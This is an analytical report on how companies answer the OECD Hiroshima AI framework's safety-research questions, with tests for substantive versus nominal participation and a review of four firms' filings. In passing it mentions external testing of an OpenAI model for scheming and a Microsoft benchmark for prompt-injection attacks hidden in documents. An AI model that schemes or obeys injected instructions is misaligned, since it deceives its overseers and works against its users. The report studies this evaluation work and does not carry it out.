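# How companies report their part in AI safety research, and how to tell whether the claims are substantive

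## What companies are asked about safety research

The Hiroshima reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations that build or use advanced AI describe how they manage its risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs it for the G7, a group of seven large democracies. The OECD asks about safety research in item 6(c) of the first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (February 2025). Safety research here means research that aims to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Organisations answer in an open text field whether they participate in "projects, collaborations, and investments in research" that support the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, along with tools for evaluating and mitigating risk.

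A company can fill that field with a list of grants and the laboratories that received them, or with two sentences about how seriously it takes safety. The OECD publishes either answer unedited and without an outside check, so every filing is a self-report. Readers who want to know whether the research exists, how large it is and whether it would have happened anyway need other evidence. How much they need depends first on what the OECD asked for.

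### The G7 process and its code of conduct

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023. Its main product for companies is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of 11 voluntary actions. Under Action 8, organisations should give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security, and to investment in measures that work against those risks. In the paragraph below that, they "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" of this kind.

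Action 8 gives broad examples of research to prioritise, including upholding democratic values, protecting children, safeguarding privacy and intellectual property, and avoiding harmful bias and disinformation. The G7 lists more severe dangers under Action 1, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. None of these is among Action 8's examples, though the phrase "addressing key risks" could cover them. A company that researched only copyright filters could fairly claim to follow Action 8.

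Two other actions also cover research, in softer terms. Under Action 1, organisations "should also endeavor to advance research and investment" in fields from security to fairness. Under Action 7, which concerns watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated content, they should collaborate and invest in research "as appropriate".

In the same document, the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools to help keep organisations accountable. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to build one. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). AI companies also helped write the questions. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 contributors, including Anthropic,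 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a few outsiders such as the non-profit SaferAI. The companies' involvement is unsurprising because the scheme is voluntary, and it may help explain why the questions are undemanding.

### Items 6(a) to 6(d)

Section 6 of the first version has four items on research and investment, and their wording follows the code closely.

In question 6(a), the OECD asks how the organisation advances research and investment in eight areas: security, safety, bias and disinformation, fairness, explainability and interpretability, transparency, robustness, "and/or trustworthiness". The list comes almost word for word from Action 1. Because of the "and/or", a company can answer the question by describing work in only one area.

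Item 6(b) concerns research on content authentication and provenance, that is, methods for telling where an image or text came from and whether AI made it. The item is the research clause of Action 7, rephrased as a question.

Item 6(c) comes from Action 8. It overlaps with 6(a), since a company that pays for a university project on interpretability could report it under either. The two differ mostly in emphasis. Item 6(a) covers everything a company does, including work by its own staff, while 6(c) is for joint projects and outside investments. Companies handled such overlaps by referring to their own earlier answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first reporting round, found that about a third of submissions relied on these cross-references.

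Item 6(d) covers research or investment to minimise socio-economic and environmental risks from AI. A company would describe here its work on problems such as the energy used in training and the workers displaced by automation.

The code calls on companies to prioritise safety research, which means giving it more than they give something else. Checking whether a company does this would require knowing what share of its research budget, staff or computing power goes to safety research, but none of the questionnaire's four items covers this. Item 6(c) uses the verb "participate", a much lower standard that a company can meet by joining a single industry consortium.

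Bogen and colleagues say first-round answers were thin partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which drew out little about what companies specifically do. Item 6(c) has the same form. Its open field allows a longer answer, but a company can meet the request by writing "yes" and adding a sentence. Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they had already put in place from what they were planning or piloting. This is a serious gap for research, because a planned collaboration can look the same on paper as a finished one.

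### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 and presented the new form as simpler and more structured, with small and medium-sized enterprises particularly in mind. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post of November 2026, gives comparison as another benefit. Several questions now pair tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how they carry it out. The research items in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* correspond to the old ones as follows.

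| Subject | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of research | 6(a): how the organisation advances research in eight areas; open text | 28: tick-list of eight areas, plus "other" and "not applicable"; 28.A: open description |
| Provenance research | 6(b): how it collaborates and invests; open text | 27.C: yes, no or not applicable; 27.D: open description |
| Projects, collaborations and investments in safety research | 6(c): whether it participates; open text | No item of its own; partnerships and funding are among the examples in 28.A |
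| Socio-economic and environmental research | 6(d): what it does to minimise risks; open text | 29: two areas to tick, or "not applicable"; 29A: examples |

The new question 28.A is in some ways better than 6(c). The OECD's examples of what to report are dedicated safety teams, funding for research programmes, open-source safety tools, publications and partnerships. The OECD also invites companies to say whether the outputs are public, shared only with partners or undisclosed, which is useful because anyone can look for an output that a company describes as public.

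In the blank Word copy of the form, an asterisk marks item 28 as required, but 28.A, the description, has none. It therefore seems that a company could tick "Safety" and leave the description empty, although the OECD's general rule is that organisations must answer every question.

The list of areas also changed. It no longer names fairness, bias or disinformation, and now includes data quality and representativeness, information integrity, and "system performance and outcomes", for which the OECD's examples are accuracy and consistency. Every company that sells an AI product works on its accuracy, so readers learn almost nothing about safety research from a tick in that box. Item 6(d), which was about minimising risks, changed in a similar way. Its replacement, item 29, is about "considerations", and the examples include AI adoption and productivity. A study of how quickly customers take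 up a company's own product would arguably fit.

Only companies that already use labels, watermarks or detection tools are now asked about provenance research, in 27.C. A company that funds watermarking research but does not yet mark its own output would have to mention this elsewhere.

Other sections cover parts of the old collaboration question, 6(c). Companies can tick "external" research initiatives as a way of finding risks (item 2) and research grants as an incentive for people to report flaws (item 4). In a table under item 6, they mark whether their work with academics on reducing risk is standing or occasional. Item 24 covers sharing research. Readers must now combine these answers with 28.A to get the information 6(c) was meant to provide.

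The OECD does not ask in either version how much a company spends on research, how many staff do it, or for partners' names or dates, though companies may volunteer these details. In version 2.0 it asks for specifics on other subjects, including web links to privacy policies, channels for reporting flaws and information about training data, but not on research. It invites an estimate of staff time and money only in an optional box at the end of Section 3, which covers the yearly cost of compliance activities.

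Four months before the launch, Bogen and colleagues recommended that the OECD mix structured and open questions, add quantitative measurements and show readers which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined. The research questions now include both types but still include no quantitative measurements. One reason to leave them out is that companies define safety research differently, so their spending figures might not be comparable. The OECD could have addressed this by asking each company to state its definition next to its figure. Bogen and colleagues themselves also warn that too many demands for detail could deter smaller firms, which is a stronger reason, though it hardly applies to the largest developers.

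### Who fills in the form and what the OECD checks

According to the OECD's answers to common questions, any organisation may report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. OpenAI, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea have all filed reports. Version 2.0 separates model developers, application developers and "deployers", who put AI systems into use. The OECD recommends item 28 to the first two groups. This is sensible because a deployer such as a railway operator that buys a chatbot has little reason to run a research programme.

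Answering the questions usually falls to one or two people in a company. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly the people who had drafted the answers. Some had mainly rearranged material that was already public. Others had to gather new information, and several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved. Many interviewees could not tell what some questions were for or how much detail to give.

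The OECD estimates on its page for the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that the form takes about three to four hours, depending on how readily the information is available. Version 2.0 has 31 numbered items, most of them with sub-questions, so the estimate allows six to eight minutes for each. In that time a company can paste in an existing description of a research programme, but it can't find out from the research teams what came of each project.

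Version 1 ends with a box that the submitter ticks to confirm that the information is "accurate and truthful" to the best of their knowledge. The Word copy of version 2.0 has no such box, but the OECD's rules for the 2.0 pilot still require organisations to attest that their submissions are accurate and true to the best of their knowledge. That qualification matters particularly for research claims, because someone in a policy department can sincerely attest to a collaboration that the researchers involved regard as dormant.

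The OECD warns above the list of filings that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit before it publishes the reports, and that the organisations alone are responsible for accuracy. Its staff do check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that the links work. They may also request supporting information, which stays private.

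The OECD may remove an organisation from its public listing if the organisation gave information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge, or acted inconsistently with its own submission. But the OECD's staff do not assess the substance of the reports, so someone outside would most likely have to raise the problem, perhaps a journalist, a former employee or a university that does not recognise the partnership a company has described.

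### Other requests that cover research

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One commitment was to prioritise research on the societal risks of AI, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. This clearly resembles Action 8 of the Hiroshima questions, but the White House provided no standard form for companies to report later what they had done.

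Before hosting the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. It set out nine areas of good practice for them to address, including research on the risks of AI. Companies answered in their own formats, so their answers are hard to compare.

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, surveys companies for its AI Safety Index. It combines their answers with evidence that its own staff collect, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company. Companies therefore know that their replies will be assessed. Hiroshima reports face no comparable grading, but the Hiroshima framework has government backing, a common set of items and an expectation that organisations will update their answers every year.

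### Who reads the answers, and what a company gains

The OECD describes the reports as a resource for policymakers, civil society and the public, and as worked examples for other companies. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences that the companies themselves have in mind: international bodies, national policymakers and regulators, business customers and technical partners, the general public, and their own employees. The intended audience probably affects what a company puts in the research section. An answer written for corporate customers may focus on testing tools, while one written for students looking for jobs may focus on the company's ideals.

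It is unclear how many people outside this circle read the reports. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the AI field, and about half were familiar with the framework but didn't know it in detail. Some staff at the reporting companies told Ema and colleagues that neither their coworkers nor outsiders yet understood why the framework mattered. The most dependable reader may be the OECD, which will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027 for its next analysis.

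A company that commits to the code and completes the form gets its name and logo on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD states that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, but appearing on a G7-backed page is still good publicity. Some companies hope to influence regulation, or to show regulators that they are ready for it. Those that sell to other businesses can use the report to answer customers' questions about risk. Salesforce makes the commercial case in a post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Many interviewees also valued the process itself, because it made departments share information and settle who was responsible for what.

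Almost none of these benefits depends on how much a company writes about its research or how good the research is. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of reports at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly, and the researchers concluded that simple scores could drive organisations away from a voluntary scheme. But Bogen and colleagues note that companies with stronger practices than their competitors have less reason to take part if outsiders cannot see the difference.

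## How substantive participation differs from nominal participation

A company can truthfully write that it participates in safety research even if its participation is only nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but adds little or no research. Substantive participation commits real resources and yields research that would not otherwise have been done. A company that joined an industry consortium but has never sent anyone to a meeting is a nominal participant. A company that pays for fifty researchers at outside universities is probably a substantive one, although the universities might have found the money elsewhere.

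### Seven tests

Most claims fall somewhere between these extremes. Seven tests help to place them, and the table gives an invented pass and fail for each.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: who, what, when, how much | "In March we paid a named university $2 million for a two-year study of deception in language models" | "We work with leading universities" |
| Scale relative to the company's means | A company with a $50 million research budget gives $5 million | A company with a $5 billion research budget gives $50,000 |
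| Additionality | A grant revives a project that had stopped for lack of money | A company announces a grant again under a new programme name |
| Independence of the researchers | An outside panel picks the projects, and the authors need no approval to publish | The company picks the question and can block the paper |
| Openness of results | The paper, the code and the failed experiments are online | "The findings inform our internal work" |
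| Effect on the company's decisions | A company delays a release because of a test that came out of the research | The findings reach the product team after launch |
| Persistence | The programme is in its fourth year and has outlived a change of leadership | One workshop and one press release |

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, created the fund. OpenAI's claim about the grant passes the specificity test because it includes the sum, the recipient and the organisation that helps administer the grant, Renaissance Philanthropy. In the same announcement OpenAI writes that "we invest heavily" in alignment and safety research, which fails the test because it includes no figure.

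Vague promises of research are common in safety policies too. Anthropic promises to "continue to research potential risks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, treats this as a high-level commitment without concrete details. Specificity proves very little by itself, but it should be the first test because the others depend on specific details. For example, nobody can ask a university about a partnership unless the company has named the university.

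How large a grant looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the fund's whole £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's grant of about £5.6 million is less than a thousandth of one per cent of that valuation. OpenAI's research budget would be a fairer comparison, because a company can't spend its valuation. The grant is also roughly a fifth of the fund's total, so a sum that costs the donor almost nothing can still matter a good deal to the recipient.

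Additionality is harder to judge, because it requires a guess at what would have happened without the grant. The British government's grants listing for *The Alignment Project* describes a £15 million fund. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that new money from the two companies took the total past £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million would explain a little under half of that increase. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI said that its money would only increase the number of vetted teams the fund could support. If so, the grant is additional for the fund. It may not be additional overall, because OpenAI could have taken the money from what it already meant to give to other outside researchers. Only OpenAI's earlier budgets would settle that.

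The grant does well on independence, since AISI oversees project selection and OpenAI said it would not influence the choice. Independence is still a matter of degree, because a researcher who hopes for a job at the company or early access to its next model has a reason to soften criticism, whoever funds the work.

Some findings, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with a weapon, are dangerous to publish. A company can still meet the standard of openness by sharing these findings with a government institute and saying publicly that it has done so.

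Research can affect decisions only if there is a route from a finding to an action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one such route, the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises specific responses once a model reaches a set level of capability. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Research that improves the tests for these thresholds can therefore change what a company does. The weakness is that the company controls every step. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that laboratories define what safety means, evaluate themselves against their own standards and interpret the results.

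Persistence matters because, according to the same paper, rivals can undercut a company by spending less on safety, so commitments tend to erode. The signs of persistence are mixed for the Alignment Project. Capacity reported that a second round of grants would follow later in 2026, but according to an undated notice on AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The notice may be older than the announcement. Either way, a single grant does not show persistence until a second one follows.

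### True statements that mislead

Outright lies about research are probably rare, since a named partner can expose them. True statements that mislead readers are a bigger problem. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, studied these in companies' environmental claims, and define greenwash as disclosing positive information without fully disclosing the negative, so as to create an overly positive image. In one of their examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean publicised its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it, and those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law is strictest.

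Five forms are especially likely in reports on safety research. The figures below are invented.

- A company relabels product work as safety research. Making a chatbot follow instructions more accurately improves the product, and it may also make the chatbot safer, so the label is hard to refute. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, adds that people often treat whatever a safety team releases as safety research by default.
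- A company counts one project under several headings. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form makes this easy, because a single university partnership can fit under several of its items.
- A company announces a multi-year sum as if it had already spent it. "We have committed $50 million" may mean $4 million paid so far and the rest due over five years, subject to review.
- A company values credits at list price. Suppose it gives researchers $1 million in credits for using its models, and serving those requests would cost it $300,000. If the researchers use half the credits, the gift has cost the company $150,000.
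- A company describes plans in the present tense. "We partner with universities to study long-term risks" can refer to a signed contract, or to one email.

Lyon has since written about a newer kind of greenwashing, about the future, according to a profile in Princeton Alumni Weekly. This kind is a particular danger in reports of AI safety research, because so many research announcements are promises. In each of the five cases, one more fact would correct the impression, such as the amount paid to date or the project's start date. If a long and otherwise detailed answer omits that fact, the reader has some reason to be suspicious.

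### Costly signals

Economists have a theory of how to tell serious parties from unserious ones when both want to look serious. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education. The employer can learn about productivity from education only if getting it takes less money, time or effort for productive people than for unproductive ones. Otherwise, everyone facing the same wages would choose the same amount of education.

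In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the others *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1. More productive workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. At 1.5, for example, the education would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75, for a raise of 1.

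A company benefits when readers believe that it takes safety research seriously. A claim about safety research separates serious companies from unserious ones only if making it costs a serious company less than that benefit and an unserious company more. Suppose the benefit is 10, and a commitment costs a serious company 6 and an unserious one 14. The serious company would gain 4 by making the commitment and the unserious one would lose 4, so only the serious company makes it and readers can trust it as a signal. A voluntary form takes either company only a few hours, so both fill it in and readers can't use it to tell them apart.

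The same commitment can be a greater burden for an unserious company than for a serious one. For example, letting outside researchers test unreleased models and publish what they find takes the same staff time at either company. A company that wants to know about its models' flaws gets useful findings in return, while one with no interest in them gets nothing useful and has more to fear from the published paper. Cash grants separate companies less well, because the burden of a grant depends mainly on how rich the donor is. A wealthy, indifferent company may find it easier to give $10 million than a small, committed one finds it to give $100,000, which is why the scale test takes a company's means into account.

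A signal can also stop separating serious companies from unserious ones. If public concern about AI pushes *B* from 10 to 20, the unserious company still comes out 6 ahead after spending 14, so both companies make the commitment. Even a signal that does separate them doesn't guarantee good research. In Spence's example, education reveals which people are already productive without making anyone more so. Similarly, a company could show real commitment by paying for a large programme that discovers nothing.

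CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 brief that distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. Sunk costs are those the sender pays at the start, as when a company builds a testing facility. Installment costs come later, as when a company agrees to ongoing verification. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back, and CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. A research pledge mostly ties hands, so its value depends on whether anyone later checks that the company kept it.

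### Cheap talk

An answer on a form is closer to what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender can send without giving anything up and the receiver can't verify. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such messages carry information. In one example, Sally knows her own ability, and an employer has one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, her words carry no information. Companies describing their safety research are usually in the second case, because nearly all of them want readers to think well of it.

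Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that when the two sides' interests differ somewhat, the sender can still communicate, but only in broad categories, and that communication becomes more informative as interests converge. In a standard numerical example, a company's true research effort is anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the company wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. An exact figure isn't credible, since every company would add a bit. But companies can credibly report "low" or "high" if the dividing line is at 0.3. Readers then take "low" to mean 0.15 on average and "high" to mean 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, and any company below 0.3 prefers to say "low". If companies want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even these two messages stop being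 credible, and readers should ignore them.

Companies sometimes have a reason to limit their exaggeration, because advertising a large programme for visiting researchers will bring in applications that could expose a false claim. Claims that invite outsiders to use something therefore deserve more trust than claims about a company's values. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly argues that ethics statements cannot signal ethical intent on their own.

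Repeated dealings can also help. Spence assumed that people enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, but there are few large AI developers, and they may file reports every year. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on strategic behaviour by AI systems, cites 1985 work by Sobel in which senders may communicate more honestly over repeated interactions to build credibility. A company can build credibility this way only if somebody eventually finds out whether its earlier reports were true.

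### When a false claim does not pay

Most claims about research are neither wholly unverifiable nor fully verified. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with this middle ground, where a sender can lie but pays a price for it. The simplest way to think about the price comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. By that logic a false claim stops paying when

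*p* × *P* > *B*,

where *p* is the chance that someone detects the falsehood and imposes a penalty, *P* is the size of the penalty and *B* is the benefit of being believed. Take *B* = 10 and *P* = 100. With a 5 per cent chance of detection the expected penalty is 5, and a false claim still earns 5 on average. At 20 per cent the expected penalty is 20 and the claim loses 10. The break-even point is 10 per cent. If the chance of detection were only 1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000.

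*B* should be the extra benefit of the false claim over an honest one. If a company could earn 7 by describing its modest programme accurately, it gains only 3 more by inflating it, so much weaker checks would be enough to deter the false claim.

Under this condition, removal from a public list is a poor deterrent on its own. If a company removed from the OECD's list loses only the benefit of being on it, *P* equals *B*, and the expected penalty can never exceed *B*, no matter how good detection is. Effective deterrence would have to come from lost customers, angry staff or the law.

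Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, applied this kind of reasoning to companies that sell AI systems. In their model, the seller does exactly as much on auditability as buyers visibly require. Its effort to reduce harm depends on the penalty and the chance that evidence comes to light. In their worked example, the best level of harm reduction for society is 0.6. A seller with locked-in customers and no independent audits chooses 0.23. Making it easier for customers to switch raises that to 0.33, and adding independent audits brings it to 0.6. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the size of the effects means little, but the model shows how a company can produce plenty of paperwork while doing little to reduce harm.

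More pressure to report honestly can lead some companies to report nothing. Lyon and Maxwell modelled a company that knows of one success and one failure, facing an activist who punishes it for reporting only the success. Selective reporting stops once the expected penalty reaches the most the company could gain from it. Some companies then report both results, but others report neither. Companies with a good reputation and poor knowledge of their own projects are the most likely to stay silent, because outsiders will assume they had nothing to report. If managers have a 50 per cent chance of knowing how a project turned out, the company stays silent when its projects succeed more than two-thirds of the time. If they have a 90 per cent chance, it stays silent only when the success rate is above about 91 per cent. Better internal records therefore make honest reporting more likely.

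### The case for nominal participation

Some thin commitments are still useful. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that costless, non-binding talk can partially coordinate companies deciding whether to enter a market. He noted that the analysis would also apply to choosing compatibility standards. Safety research has similar coordination problems. Developers gain from using the same format to report dangerous flaws, or from not all building the same test, and a consortium that does little except hold meetings may be enough to arrange this. Farrell also found that talk could not achieve complete coordination if the companies' interests conflicted even slightly.

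Weak commitments can also become stronger. When a company publicly promises to support outside research, its employees can cite that promise in budget meetings. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* raises the possibility that norms spread from the leading companies to the rest. Environmental reporting provides some support for this. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) identifies outside scrutiny and the spread of global transparency norms as key influences on whether companies disclose selectively.

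Small firms may only be able to make small contributions. A company with twelve employees can't endow a research centre, and having one engineer spend a day a month on a shared test could be a larger sacrifice for it than a seven-figure grant is for OpenAI. Dismissing such contributions would leave safety research to the biggest developers, which already have the most influence over what counts as safe.

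*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics-washing, in which ethics helps a company's reputation but places no binding constraint on the company. A membership that satisfies journalists and customers may remove the pressure to do more.

Records from the years after a company joins would help show which of these happened. If joining builds contacts, members should start projects with members they had not worked with before. If it creates norms, members should adopt the group's tests and sometimes do something inconvenient because they promised to. Small contributions should grow as the company does. A comparison with similar companies that stayed out is essential, because companies already planning to invest in safety may be the most likely to join. If the members' research looks no different from the non-members' after three years, the membership was probably nominal.

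## What companies wrote in their reports

Twenty-five organisations, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States, filed reports under the first version of the Hiroshima framework between February and December 2025, according to the OECD's public list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed in the same week of April, used the same form and had enough staff to complete it, so it is fair to compare their reports.

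The companies' answers on safety research have little in common. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly referred readers to other sources, Google gave a few headline figures, and Microsoft wrote about three thousand words, with some passages repeated.

### Answers that point elsewhere

Item 6(c) asked whether a company takes part in projects, collaborations and investments in safety research. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the whole answer is a reference to question 5(b), which is about labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. Under 5(b), OpenAI lists four things:

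- It sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for recording where an image or video came from.
- It puts watermarks in the output of its voice and video generators.
- It has launched a $2 million fund with Microsoft, the Societal Resilience Fund, to support "AI education and understanding".
- It has joined a task force on synthetic content at NIST, the US standards agency.

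Very little of this is safety research, although work on provenance bears on trustworthiness, which the question also covers. The cross-reference is probably a mistake. OpenAI gave the same one-line answer to 6(b), the question on provenance research, where it makes sense, and someone seems to have copied it into the next box. The OECD checks that organisations have answered every question, but it evidently accepts a cross-reference as an answer.

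Microsoft also reports the $2 million fund in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), describing its purpose as AI education for voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI names three of the organisations the fund supports: AARP, which represents older Americans, International IDEA, which promotes democracy, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Neither company reports how much of the money it contributed. Anyone who added up the sums in the two filings would count the money twice and would count public education as research.

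OpenAI works with outsiders much more than its answer to 6(c) suggests. In Section 1 of the same filing, it reports agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes, signed in August 2024, to collaborate on safety research, testing and evaluation. It also names two independent groups that tested its o1 model. METR tested how well the model could carry out tasks and AI research on its own, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming, or pursuing hidden aims. The filing links to the document where OpenAI published their findings. Other people can check these claims because they name the organizations involved and give a date or a product, and they would have made a decent answer to 6(c).

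OpenAI's answer to 6(a) is better than its answer to 6(c), but uneven. For its own research, it links to papers on fairness and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. For outside research, it mentions grants, fellowships, partnerships with academic laboratories and non-profits, and "challenge programs", but gives no recipients, sums or dates. It gives more detail in Section 7, on the benefits of AI, where it reports giving cash, credits and advice to eight non-profits and describes the work of three of them by name.

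In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 30 of the 39 answers only refer readers to parts of the company's website, mainly a set of pages called the Transparency Hub. Anthropic lists five sections of the hub for 6(a) and one, "Risk Assessment and Mitigation", for 6(c). Section 6 of the filing therefore contains no information about research.

The website does contain some answers to 6(c). In the July 2026 version of the hub, they are scattered across the five parts of "Risk Assessment and Mitigation", which are mostly about how Anthropic tests and monitors its own models. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR as outside testers, and mentions that it helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. It adds that it partners with academic researchers and "may fund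 third-party evaluations", which leaves open whether it funds any. Anthropic states more clearly that it has launched an initiative to pay for outside evaluations, but it does so in a different section, on technical standards. It mentions its free credits for researchers in a third section, on public benefit, so anyone following the directions in 6(c) would miss both the initiative and the credits.

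The hub is also a live page, so the material cited in the filing has changed since April 2025. The section Anthropic cited now covers a compliance document from December 2025 and a policy update from February 2026. Some headings have changed too. For example, the filing cites "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats", and the closest match is now "Information Sharing on Risks". Without an archived copy, readers can't tell what Anthropic was claiming when it filed.

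Citing a web page in a report is reasonable because one page can serve several frameworks and the company can correct it as things change. Under most parts of its hub, Anthropic lists the voluntary commitments that the text relates to, including the Hiroshima code and the pledges companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The OECD could keep these advantages and still have a fixed record by asking companies to attach a dated copy of whatever they cite.

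### Answers with figures

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins its answer to question 6(c) by restating the question as a claim: "We actively participate in, collaborate on, and invest in projects advancing AI safety". Google then lists research on children and vulnerable groups, misinformation, equity, human rights and democratic values, closely following the examples in Action 8 of the code. Its concrete evidence is the Google Academic Research Awards, whose 2024 winners it announced that October. Google says the programme also covers climate change, quantum computing and the optimisation of infrastructure, so only part of it can count as safety research.

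Google's answer to 6(a) is stronger because outsiders can test some of its claims. The company reports more than 300 published papers on "responsible AI topics". Anyone can look for them in its online archives, but Google doesn't give a starting year or define responsible AI. In its answer to 4(g), it describes "many" of the same papers as relevant to addressing or managing risk, which implies that some are not. Outsiders can easily count the papers, but they would have to read them to decide how many are safety research.

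Google also cites the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers who study and test advanced models. Google created the fund with other members of the Frontier Model Forum. It began with $10 million, but Google does not report how much it contributed, so several companies could each present the full sum as their achievement. Google's answer 6(a) refers readers to 1(h) for a description of the fund, but the description is in 1(f). This error is less serious than OpenAI's, and it suggests that neither company assigned anyone to check cross-references.

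Microsoft's Section 6, which starts about three-quarters of the way through a very long document, has far more checkable detail than the other three. Microsoft reports that a fellowship programme has produced 13 research collaborations between its own researchers and 24 outside scholars and experts. It also describes a benchmark, available on the code-sharing site GitHub, for attacks that hide instructions in the documents a model reads. Its Digital Crimes Unit is leading a project on criminal misuse of AI with the US Secret Service and Germany's Federal Criminal Police, funded in part by Europol. A false claim about that project would be risky because any of the three police bodies could contradict it.

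Microsoft also says who receives certain research findings and what they do with them. Some of its researchers study the risks of people using chatbots for emotional support. They work with the internal team that handles sensitive uses of AI, and that team uses their findings in its guidance for the engineers who build such systems. Microsoft doesn't give an example of a product that changed as a result.

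Microsoft's answer is weakened by including a great deal of research on subjects other than AI safety. The largest sum in 6(a) is $20 million in computing credits for the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives academics access to computing power. Microsoft had provided 38 grants by the time it filed. It lists seven fields for them, starting with molecular biology and drug discovery and ending with "AI privacy, safety, and security". If the grants were spread evenly, five or six would be for safety, but Microsoft doesn't give the split. The contribution is also in kind, so it may cost Microsoft much less than $20 million.

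Another Microsoft programme gives academics access to advanced models, and its research community has published more than 300 papers. This outside research has three aims, one of which is to speed up discoveries in the natural sciences. The total is therefore hardly comparable with Google's figure of 300, which counts Google's own papers on responsible AI.

PromptWizard is the clearest case of product work under a safety heading. It automatically rewrites the instructions people give to a language model to improve the model's performance. Microsoft reports testing it on more than 45 tasks and finding it more accurate and efficient than competing tools. Its average accuracy fell only from 87 to 81.9 per cent when it had 5 examples to learn from instead of 25. These results are useful to customers, but Microsoft doesn't connect them to any risk. However, the OECD's question also covered robustness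 and trustworthiness, and a company could argue that a more accurate system is more trustworthy.

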